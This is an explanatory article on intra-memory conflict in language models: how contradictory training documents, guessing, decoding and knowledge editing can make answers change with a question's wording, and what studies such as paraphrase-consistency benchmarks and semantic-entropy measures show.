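# Conflicting facts stored in a language model, and answers that change with the wording of the question

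## What does it mean for a language model to store conflicting facts?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and answers questions using patterns extracted from a very large collection of documents. Those documents contradict one another on many points, and a model trained on them may change its answer when a user rewords the question. Computer scientists study this mostly as a problem of reliability, but it also raises the philosophical question of whether such a program believes one of the claims, both, or neither.

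Suppose a model is trained on some documents that give the birthplace of Ada Marsh, an invented person, as Leeds, and others that give it as York. One user asks "Where was Ada Marsh born?" and gets the answer Leeds. Another asks "Which city does Ada Marsh come from by birth?" and gets York. The questions mean the same thing and she had only one birthplace, so at least one answer is false. The model may have stored both claims, with each wording bringing out one of them, but the same pair of answers could also arise in other ways. Distinguishing these explanations requires some understanding of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

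### From documents to answers

Developers train a language model by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output, to make the token that did come next more probable. A document with the sentence "Ada Marsh was born in Leeds" makes "Leeds" a little more probable after "Ada Marsh was born in". A document with "York" in that sentence makes "York" a little more probable and the other tokens together less probable, since all the probabilities must add up to 1.

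Each document slightly changes the model's weights, numbers that a great many other documents also change, so the two sentences are not filed away as separate records. Saying that a model "stores" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights let it produce the claim when the claim is not in the prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers call the information a model can produce from its weights alone its parametric knowledge, even when that information is false.

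This first stage of training is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model, often to reduce its false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard tests work against that aim. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that signals its uncertainty.

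When someone uses the finished model, it computes probabilities for the next token after the prompt, the program adds a token, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer *a*, consisting of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, to a question *q* is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

The answer distribution for a question is the set of probabilities a model gives to all possible answers when the question is worded in one exact way. Suppose that "Where was Ada Marsh born?" gives Leeds 0.6, York 0.3 and all other places together 0.1, while asking which city she comes from gives Leeds 0.35 and York 0.55. The computation starts from the prompt's tokens rather than their meaning, so the model's design does not guarantee that two wordings of the same question produce the same distribution.

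The program still has to pick an answer, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt yields the same answer every time. With the numbers above, one question always gets Leeds and the other always gets York. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the question "Where was Ada Marsh born?" would by itself produce Leeds about 60 times in 100 and York about 30 times. Someone who asked both questions once and got Leeds and York could not tell whether the rewording or chance had made the difference. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used deterministic decoding to rule out chance and still found answers that changed with the wording.

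Greedy decoding can give a perfectly repeatable answer, but that answer is a poor guide to the model's distribution over answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that picking the most probable token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct one more probability. For example, if the correct answer is York, the model might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.40, "York" 0.30 and "the city of York" 0.25. Greedy decoding then produces "Leeds", although York has 0.55 in total, because York's probability is split between answers that begin with different tokens.

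### Where claims can clash

The usual terms for these problems come from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, which sorts conflicts by where the contradictory claims are. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what is stored in the weights. For example, a user pastes in a letter that gives Ada Marsh's birthplace as Leeds, but the model would have answered York without it. In an inter-context conflict, two texts within the prompt contradict each other, as when a search tool fetches one web page that gives Leeds and another that gives York. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradictory claims are all stored in the weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this scheme.

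The last kind is harder to study than the others because an investigator can't read the conflicting claims in the weights, or remove one and try again, as they could with two pasted documents. The weights contain no line of text for Leeds or for York, so the investigator has to infer that both claims are there.

Xu and colleagues trace intra-memory conflict to three causes. They consider training data the main one and describe two ways it can produce conflict. First, text gathered from the internet contains inaccuracies, and a model may absorb them along with the correct claims. Second, models pick up superficial associations between words that often occur together, so two wordings of a question can set off different associations. If "come from" happened to occur more often near York than near Leeds, in documents that had nothing to do with Ada Marsh, that alone might tip the model towards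 York on the second question, even if no two documents disagreed about her.

The second cause they list is decoding. Sampling can produce different answers to an identical prompt, and because each token influences the ones after it, one different token can change a whole paragraph. Decoding is an odd item on the list because sampling stores nothing in the weights. It turns a spread of probabilities into visibly different answers, whatever produced the spread.

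The remaining cause is knowledge editing, which changes one fact by altering a model's weights, without retraining it. The change often doesn't carry over to every situation where the fact matters. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The edit works on that sentence alone, but when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before it, the model goes back to Biden. The question contains the old name, so part of the effect might come from the prompt rather than from the model's memory, but Xie and colleagues also found traces of the old answer inside the edited models.

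What these causes have in common is their result, answers that vary. They do not all leave the model in the same condition.

### One term, three meanings

In the longer version of their survey, Xu and colleagues define intra-memory conflict as a behavior in which a model gives different responses to inputs that have the same meaning but different forms. Their introduction instead attributes the different responses to "conflicting knowledge embedded within the LLM's parameters." *Memory vs. Context?* also treats the different answers as a sign of an underlying inconsistency.

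Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, use the idea of conflict in three senses. In their abstract, a conflict arises when a model's parametric knowledge encodes inconsistent information about one subject. In their review of earlier work, it means that a model gives different responses to similar inputs. In their experiment, the conflict is between training documents. A biography counts as conflicting if the collection contains another biography of the same person that differs from it in exactly one detail. They wrote such pairs for 1,000 invented people, and single biographies for 1,000 others.

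The term may refer to a behaviour (the answers diverge), a history (the training documents disagreed) or an internal state (two signals compete in the network). A signal here is a contribution to the computation that would by itself lead to one definite answer, and that an experimenter could in principle remove while leaving the competing signal in place. Each of the three can occur without the other two. They are easy to confuse because, in the obvious story about Ada Marsh, the disagreement between documents left two signals in the network, and those signals produced two answers.

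Suppose first that no document mentions Ada Marsh's birthplace. The model may still name a town when asked, and a small change of wording may be enough to make it name another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The model was almost certainly guessing, rather than drawing on three groups of documents that each gave a different date. Their mathematical analysis supports this reading, since it shows that pretraining leads to false statements even when the documents contain no errors. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least the share of those facts that occur only once in the documents. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, a model should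 get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

A guess of this kind can look exactly like a conflict. If a model's training documents showed only that Ada Marsh came from a city in Yorkshire, the model might give Leeds and York a probability of about one half each. So might a model trained on equal numbers of documents for the two claims. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, acknowledge that missing information and competing information can both flatten the answer distribution. They nevertheless use semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, to estimate intra-memory conflict, which they describe as a condition of the model's parameters. To test this measure, they compare it with how often people have edited a fact on Wikidata, a public database, as a proxy for disagreement in the training documents. Their study again involves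 all three senses, but they do not observe the state directly.

Now suppose that ninety documents put Ada Marsh's birth in York and ten in Leeds, and that training left a signal only for York. The documents disagree, but the model always answers York and the network has no conflict to reconcile. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, notes that a training collection could include accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii along with conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya. If a model trained on both answers Hawaii however one asks, the disagreement in its training data does not show in its behaviour. Such outcomes seem to be common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in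 *Formality is Favored*, trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people, birthplaces included, and found that the models favoured claims from the kind of source that agreed with most of the other data.

However, a model can favour one claim without having learned only that claim. Li and colleagues' score counts how often the model gives one of two rival statements the higher probability. A model could prefer York every time and still give Leeds a substantial probability. A model with no trace of the minority claim is therefore a limiting case, and Li and colleagues' results do not show that any real model has reached it.

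A model can also hold conflicting signals when its training documents agree and its answers don't change with the wording. Suppose every training document says York, and an engineer then edits the model so that it answers Leeds. If the edit suppresses the old signal without erasing it, both signals are present. If the model still answers Leeds under every wording anyone tries, the York signal can't be detected from its answers. The edited models of Xie and colleagues come close to this, except that the right prefix brings the old answer back.

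Gekhman and colleagues provide separate evidence that a language model can contain information that never appears in its answers. They trained a simple classifier to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, using the numbers the model computes internally. In 9% of their questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 sampled answers. This does not prove that two stored claims were competing, because the model's wrong answers may have been guesses.

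The philosophical questions depend on the model's internal state. The model that stores only that the answer is a Yorkshire city and the model with two competing signals may give identical answers to both questions about Ada Marsh. It would be strange to say that the first model, which is guessing, has one belief in Leeds and another in York, or a mind divided into compartments. For the second model, these are at least serious proposals. Some philosophers take belief to consist in patterns of behaviour, so they would count answers as part of a belief and not only as evidence of it. But they too would want to see a much wider pattern than the replies to two questions.

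Most measurements, by contrast, concern a model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues list eleven datasets for studying knowledge conflicts, but only one is for intra-memory conflict, and it tests models with paraphrases. Two years later, Pham and colleagues could name only two notable earlier studies of the subject. Researchers measure behaviour more often partly because anyone can put reworded questions to a commercial model, while only those who have its weights can look for signals inside it. Researchers who see only the answers have to infer the model's internal state from them. Faghih and colleagues, for example, take a correct answer to at least one paraphrase as a sign that the knowledge is present. This inference is weaker when a guess is more likely to be right. A lucky guess at a date of birth is unlikely, but if someone is known to come from either Leeds or York, a guess at which city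 would be right half the time.

The two users got different answers to questions with the same meaning, and the neutral name for this is paraphrase inconsistency. One hypothesis about its cause is intra-memory conflict in the strict sense, meaning that the model's parametric knowledge contains incompatible claims.

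## How often does rewording change the answer, and when is a conflict the cause?

Researchers can measure paraphrase inconsistency fairly easily by rewording questions with known answers several times each and counting how often a model's answer changes, though the count doesn't show why it changes. Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, did this with ParaRel, a collection of reworded factual queries, and found that models often answered inconsistently. Lunardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that rewording test questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their ranking largely the same.

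### Thirteen models and four tests

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, with deterministic decoding, on samples from four sets of questions. SimpleQA (1,129 sampled questions) asks for short facts, and TruthfulQA (511) asks questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152) contain math problems. The models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), two Llama models from Meta with 8 billion weights each, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. All 13 came out by the spring of 2025, so the rates below may not hold for newer models.

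Paraphrases in a study of this kind must keep the question's meaning, since a question that asks for something else should get a different answer. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to vary either the structure of the question or its tone. The researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the two versions asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Five people also reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test.

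For the two factual tests, the researchers graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose that York is the right answer for Ada Marsh and that a model responds to five wordings like this:

| Wording | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | York | Correct |
| Paraphrase 1 | Leeds | Incorrect |
| Paraphrase 2 | Leeds | Incorrect |
| Paraphrase 3 | Hull | Incorrect |
| Paraphrase 4 | "I don't know" | Not attempted |

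An ordinary test uses only the original wording, so the model gets full marks, but its average accuracy over the five wordings is 20%. The majority vote is the most common grade, here "incorrect". This differs from the original grade, so the question counts as a mismatch. The mismatch rate is the share of such questions in the whole test. Two flip rates measure changes from and to a correct answer. The first is the share of initially correct answers that the majority vote overturns, and the second is the share of initial failures that it turns into correct answers.

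The question about Ada Marsh counts towards best-case accuracy, which requires a right answer under at least one wording, but not towards reliable accuracy, which requires a right answer under every wording. Faghih and colleagues also calculate the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different grades. If *P*ₗ is the share of wordings with grade *l*, that chance is 1 − Σ*P*ₗ², which in the example is 1 − (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.56.

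Rewording usually changed the models' average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. Qwen-3 1.7B, for example, got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right both in their original wording and by majority vote, yet 23.1% of the questions were mismatches. Its flip rates imply that about 5.7% of the questions went from right to wrong and about the same share went from wrong to right, which left its accuracy unchanged.

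The study also reports the share of questions that received more than one grade, which was highest, at 47.6%, for the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K. I would not rely on this measure, because the study's tables disagree. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, one table gives 78.7% for the questions the model first got right and 45.8% for the rest, so the overall rate must fall between those two, but another table gives it as 39.8%.

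### What the mismatches consist of

Faghih and colleagues take much of this instability as a sign that a model has the relevant knowledge but does not retrieve it consistently. The table below shows their figures for SimpleQA as rounded percentages of the questions. The last two columns follow from their flip rates.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Correct, every wording | Correct, at least one wording | Mismatch | Mismatches involving a correct answer | Switches between wrong answer and refusal |
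|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 7.6 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 49.2 | 13.9 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of questions right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, with a mismatch rate of 21.8%. It lost 41.5% of its original correct answers and gained correct answers on 1.6% of the other questions, which together account for 5.2 points of the mismatch rate. The remaining 16.6 points, about three quarters of the total, are questions on which it gave a wrong answer under one condition and declined to answer under the other.

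When a model gives a wrong answer to one wording and "I don't know" to another, the cause seems more likely to be a borderline choice between guessing and declining than stored claims for both Leeds and York. A conflict could still cause some refusals, if two rival answers left neither probable enough to give. But most of a weak model's mismatches on SimpleQA are not pairs of contradictory answers. Most of GPT-4.1's mismatches, by contrast, do involve a correct answer.

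The same grading also misses contradictions between wrong answers. If Ada Marsh had been born in Hull, a model that alternated between Leeds and York would be marked "incorrect" every time and count as perfectly consistent. On the mathematical tests, the researchers also compared the numbers themselves, which gives some idea of how much this matters. On MATH-500, GPT-3.5's answers to two wordings had a 0.13 chance of receiving different grades, but a 0.35 chance of being different numbers. For GPT-4.1, the chances were 0.03 and 0.05. The researchers report no such comparison for the factual tests, so the rate at which the models gave two different wrong names or dates is unknown.

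Larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent on average, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate on TruthfulQA in all six Qwen-3 models, but on SimpleQA it raised the rate in four of them, from 15.0% to 20.5% in the largest. Working through a problem can correct an arithmetic error, but it may do little to help a model recall someone's birthplace if the model has no other way to work out the fact.

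As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues also told each model to write several paraphrases of a question and then use them as context for a single answer. The share of correct answers on a subset of SimpleQA rose in six of seven models, and the researchers conclude that the method partly recovers knowledge that the original wording failed to bring out. But the gains were small, and in five of the seven models wrong answers increased by more than correct ones, so the main effect on most of these models was to make them guess more. With GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which means only about one in ten of its additional answers was correct. GPT-4.1 did better, with 2.4 points more correct answers and 0.2 points more wrong ones.

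### Keeping the question and changing its surroundings

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, kept the wording of the question the same and put a sentence before it that was on topic but didn't help answer it. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." before a question about a record that the singer Rosalía released in 2019. If the added sentence changes the answer, the wording of the question can't be the cause.

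They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with added sentences. They define cross-contextual consistency as 1 − *D*, where *D* is the distance between the two distributions of answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the added sentences made no difference. To check that the sentences were neutral, they compared the number of correct answers with and without them on a high-school statistics test. Across 26 models, the differences centred near zero.

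The score predicted whether an answer was correct. A common measure of this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On a revised version of SimpleQA, averaged over 16 models, this probability was 0.82 for stability under irrelevant sentences, 0.79 for agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, and 0.77 for agreement among answers to paraphrases. It was 0.49 for the models' stated confidence, which therefore did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

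The new score is only modestly better than paraphrase agreement here. Its advantage is larger on calibration, which is how closely a score matches the actual rate of correct answers. The average gap between the two was 0.17 for the new score and 0.41 for paraphrase agreement. Results were also much weaker on the statistics test, where the new score reached only 0.60, and for the small model GPT-4.1-nano it was no better than chance. Newer models tended to be more stable than older ones on that test, which is at least a reason not to assume that older models' rates apply to their successors.

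Wu and colleagues interpret instability as a sign that an answer is poorly grounded in what the model has learned. That fits ignorance at least as well as conflict. Their score could also miss a conflict, because it measures the shift between two distributions, not the spread within either. If a model answered Leeds 60% of the time and York 40% of the time, both with and without the irrelevant sentence, it would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues also found questions on which models gave stable but wrong answers, which they attribute to misconceptions the models share.

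### Other reasons for a changed answer

If a conflict makes a model change its answer, the model should keep giving the same few competing answers, and these should match claims in the training documents. Removing the documents that support one answer before training should make that answer disappear, or at least become much rarer. We would expect different results under the other explanations.

The simplest explanation for a changed answer is that the model doesn't know and is guessing. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types, according to the kind of causal claim each one made. Four of the models spread their probability almost evenly over the four options. Their average entropy, a measure of spread, was between 1.32 and 1.35, and the maximum for four options is ln 4,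 or about 1.39. Their accuracy was close to or below the 25% expected from random choice. When probabilities are this close, even a tiny effect of the wording can change which option is most likely.

Guessing can also concentrate probability on one option. One Qwen model in the same study had an average entropy of 0.29 and usually gave its chosen option a probability above 95%, but it was right 32.8% of the time. A concentrated distribution is therefore not proof of knowledge, and a model could assign high probability to one guess under one wording and to a different guess under another.

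A better test for guessing is to ask the model the same two questions with Ada Marsh's name replaced by another invented name that appears in no training document. If the model still answers Leeds to one wording and York to the other, the answers come from general associations and not from anything it learned about Marsh. If the pattern appears only with her name, and the training data included documents for both cities, conflict becomes much more plausible.

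The model may instead have learned a single, correct claim that some wordings fail to bring out. Faghih and colleagues favour this account, and suggest that different wordings activate different associations in the network. Of the questions GPT-4.1 initially got wrong, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly for 20.4% on SimpleQA and 44.8% on TruthfulQA. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, since each paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess.

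Failed retrieval and conflicting facts should produce different errors. A model that has learned only York, but sometimes fails to retrieve it, should refuse to answer or name various plausible towns, whereas a model that has also learned Leeds should repeatedly give Leeds when it is wrong. The published grades can't distinguish these patterns because "Leeds" and "Hull" both count as incorrect. Researchers would have to compare the wrong answers with one another and then with the training documents.

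The two questions may also differ in what they assume. "Which city does Ada Marsh come from by birth?" assumes that she was born in a city, while "Where was Ada Marsh born?" does not. If she had been born in a village outside York, a model could reasonably answer "York" to the first question and name the village in answer to the second, without storing any conflicting facts.

The checks on paraphrases reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. On SimpleQA, people disagreed with the automatic check on about 3% of pairs. If 3% of paraphrases changed the question, about 22% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty one. A majority vote can still come out the same despite one faulty paraphrase, but that paraphrase can distort measures that depend on every wording or on any one wording.

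Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with a stricter filter, which required GPT-5 to agree that each paraphrase preserved the meaning. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7%. The stricter filter also left slightly fewer paraphrases per question, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, faulty paraphrases may explain a good part of the small inconsistency that the strongest models showed in arithmetic, while the weaker model's inconsistency seems real.

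Finally, a model may learn a fact in one direction and not in the other. Berglund and colleagues (2023) described the best-known case, the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to infer that B is A. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a related imbalance in ordinary pretraining. They used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and counted how often people and places occurred in 11 terabytes of text. They then took relations that hold in both directions, such as siblings, spouses, neighbouring territories or twin towns, and asked the models about each pair both ways round.

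One of the models accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. The models generally recognised a fact more readily when the frequently mentioned name came before the rare one. When both names were frequent, He and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two orders. They counted a fact as recognised if the model accepted it under any of up to 36 combinations of alternative names, a generous standard that they applied equally to both directions.

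This can happen even if no document denies that the Maradonas are brothers. To distinguish such an asymmetry from a conflict, an investigator can keep the sentence pattern fixed, swap the names, and see whether the errors depend on their order. The asymmetry would be a poor explanation for the different answers to the original questions about Ada Marsh, since both give her name and ask for a place. It might matter more if one user asked where she was born and another asked which people were born in York.

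### Edit histories as a sign of conflict

Marjanović and colleagues chose facts whose edit histories suggested that the training documents disagreed, then looked for the effects, rather than starting with inconsistent answers and looking for a cause.

Their dataset has three groups of questions. The 2,500 static facts had no recorded edits on Wikidata. The 2,495 temporal facts had between 2 and 23. The 694 disputable facts came from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects, in which one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back. The researchers removed edits by anonymous users, to exclude vandalism, and had people check the questions. The checkers' agreement was fairly low, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

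They then measured semantic entropy, following a method by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023). They sampled ten answers to each question, and a second model sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "York" and "the city of York" would count together. The probability of a group *g* is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

p(*g* | *q*) = Σ P(*a* | *q*), for the sampled answers *a* in *g*

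With *V* groups, they estimate the semantic entropy of the question *q* as

SE(*q*) ≈ −(1/*V*) × [log p(*g*₁ | *q*) + … + log p(*g*ᵥ | *q*)]

If the answers about Ada Marsh fell into two groups, Leeds with a probability of 0.6 and York with 0.3, the result would be −½ × (ln 0.6 + ln 0.3), or about 0.86.

The paper's abstract states that the models showed more intra-memory conflict with changeable facts than with facts that have a single answer. Its results are less uniform. These are the figures for questions without any supporting passage in the prompt:

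| Model | Entropy, static | Entropy, temporal | Entropy, disputable | Accuracy, static | Accuracy, temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 | 13.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 | 12.4% | 8.7% |

Only Mistral had higher entropy for both temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. In Llama-2, temporal facts had lower entropy than static ones, and in Qwen2, disputable facts had very slightly lower entropy than static ones. Several of these differences between kinds of fact are small compared with the differences between models.

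Low accuracy is a more serious problem. The models got only about 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions right, so they had apparently not learned most of the facts, including static ones that documents had no reason to disagree on. Comparing static and changeable facts is supposed to show how conflict affects facts the models have learned, but here it may mostly compare one set of guesses with another. The researchers didn't calculate accuracy for the disputable questions because those have no single accepted answer.

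Differences in entropy between the groups of facts could also partly reflect how wordy the answers were. The reported averages run from 10 to 19, whereas the ordinary entropy of ten answers could not exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, if the probabilities of the answer groups added up to 1. The averages are higher because the formula uses the probability of each complete answer, and a long answer has a very low probability even when its content is certain. Suppose a model always gives York as Ada Marsh's birthplace, but in a different 20-token sentence each time, with a probability of one half for every token. Ten such answers form one group with a total probability of about 0.00001, so the formula gives an entropy of about 11.6, when a measure of the spread over meanings should give zero.

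In the second half of the experiment, Marjanović and colleagues added a Wikipedia passage containing an answer to the prompt, sometimes after replacing that answer with a similar name. They counted how often each model switched from its earlier response to the passage's answer. Llama-2 switched in 78% of static cases but only 61% of temporal ones. The figures were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45% for Qwen2. Every model also switched less often on disputable facts than on static ones, although the gap was only 2 points for Qwen2.

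This result is more consistent than the one for entropy, and it isn't what ignorance alone would suggest. A guessed answer should be easy to change, and the models were slightly less accurate on the temporal facts than on the static ones. Competition between stored claims is one possible explanation.

However, semantic entropy did not predict which answers would change. In Llama-2, its correlation with how far a passage shifted the model's answers was 0.003. The number of edits to a fact had a correlation of −0.27, so passages tended to have less effect on frequently edited facts. If entropy measured conflict, and conflict made a model resist correction, answers with higher entropy should have shifted less. Marjanović and colleagues accept that semantic entropy may also reflect other things, such as words that often occur together.

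The edit count is therefore the better predictor, but possibly for reasons unrelated to the model's memory. Frequently edited facts may concern different subjects from rarely edited ones. A Wikipedia passage about a footballer's career, for instance, may name several clubs, which could make the intended answer harder to pick out regardless of what the model has stored. Researchers also can't tell from an edit to a database entry how many training documents supported the old version or the new one. They can only be sure of that if they write the contradictory documents themselves and train a model on them.

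## What does training do with two contradictory claims?

When experimenters write the contradictory documents themselves, they know how often each claim appears and how it is worded. Their results are easier to judge when compared with what a perfectly trained model would learn from the same documents, and even that model can contradict itself.

### What a perfect predictor would learn

For each token in a training document, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half and about 4.6 for one hundredth. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty, called the cross-entropy loss.

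Suppose that a certain string of words about Ada Marsh occurs many times in the documents, and that Leeds follows it in a fraction *f* of cases and York in the rest. If the model gives Leeds a probability *p* and York 1 − *p*, its average loss at that point is

L(*p*) = −*f* ln *p* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*f*/*p* + (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *f*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so that point is its minimum. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency after those words, regardless of which answer is true. The same holds for more than two answers.

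Now take 100 documents about Ada Marsh that use two different phrases for her birthplace:

| Words before the place name | Leeds | York | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Marsh was born in" | 50 | 10 | Leeds 83%, York 17% |
| "Ada Marsh hails from" | 10 | 30 | Leeds 25%, York 75% |

Leeds outnumbers York 60 to 40 across the whole collection. Yet even when training has worked correctly, greedy decoding completes the first sentence with Leeds and the second with York.

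A model could avoid the contradiction by ignoring the phrase and giving Leeds 60% every time. Its average loss on the place names would be 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the model that contradicts itself. So when the phrase helps predict which claim will follow, training pushes the model towards using it.

The odds of Leeds against York can be split into two factors. One is the overall odds, 60 to 40, or 1.5. The other is how much more common the phrase is in the Leeds documents than in the York documents:

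"born in": 1.5 × (50/60) ÷ (10/40) = 5

"hails from": 1.5 × (10/60) ÷ (30/40) = 0.33

York is the more likely answer after "hails from" because the York documents use that phrase 4.5 times as often as the Leeds documents do, which more than offsets the Leeds majority. If both groups of documents used the two phrases in the same proportions, the best prediction would be 60% Leeds after either phrase, and greedy decoding would always give Leeds. Contradictory documents therefore make the answer change with the wording only if they also tend to word their claims differently.

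Real models depart from this baseline in several ways. They use the same weights for both phrases instead of keeping a separate tally for each, so what a model learns from one can affect its predictions after the other. A hundred documents among billions may also have too little effect on the weights for the model to reproduce any frequencies. And users mostly ask questions instead of supplying half a sentence to complete. The derivation applies to "Where was Ada Marsh born?" only if we assume that the model treats it like the statements containing "born in".

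### How far answers follow frequency

In ordinary pretraining, models recall frequent facts far more reliably than rare ones. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-weight OLMo model through training and tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mentioned both its subject and the correct answer. Late in training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the rate of correct answers was 0.93.

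That figure describes the general trend much better than individual facts. For English, the best simple rule was to predict a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned both names, and it was right for 82% of the facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting a correct answer every time would have been almost as accurate.

Comparing languages is useful here because a translation is a drastic rewording. If models learned each wording of a fact separately, a fact that was common in English and rare in Catalan would be available only in English. Liu and colleagues found that some rare facts carried over from English, mainly for certain kinds of relation involving names, but the effect was limited, and the gap between English and most other languages persisted throughout training. Their counts cover only the correct answers, so they don't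 show what happens when a contradictory claim is also common.

Researchers have to change the frequency to find out whether it causes the difference. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) did so in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, a study of errors that models make despite having the relevant knowledge. Like the calculation above, their theory divides the odds between two answers into overall strength and association with the words of the question.

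The researchers invented 50 pairs of people who had four facts in common and one that told them apart. Suppose Ada Marsh and Ben Hale both play chess and keep bees, but the training texts mention chess more often for Ada and bees more often for Ben. Neither hobby can distinguish between them. The researchers trained three existing models further on texts with this kind of imbalance, changing only the last four layers of each. They then compared prompts containing one or the other shared fact, and measured how far the choice of fact moved the model towards the person whose texts had mentioned it more often.

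| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

The numbers are differences in log-probability per token, averaged over three runs, and the dose is the degree of imbalance in how often the two claims appear. In all three models, each increase in the dose pushed answers further in the predicted direction, but the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral as in Llama.

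In a separate test, on questions about real scientists, Tong and colleagues neutralised one keyword at a time by replacing the model's internal representation of it with an average one. This changed the balance between the two candidate answers by an average of 0.45 when the model had answered wrongly and 0.50 when it had answered correctly. A single keyword can therefore shift the balance considerably without causing an error.

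Both results fit the arithmetic for Ada Marsh, but neither involves a contradiction like her two claimed birthplaces, since two people can both play chess.

### Newspapers against novels

In an early controlled study, Li and colleagues trained a model on deliberately contradictory claims. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. They then made a second, conflicting set of details for each person and wrote up the two sets in different styles, such as a newspaper report and a novel. Each set appeared in five differently worded biographies, and the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all ten biographies of each person.

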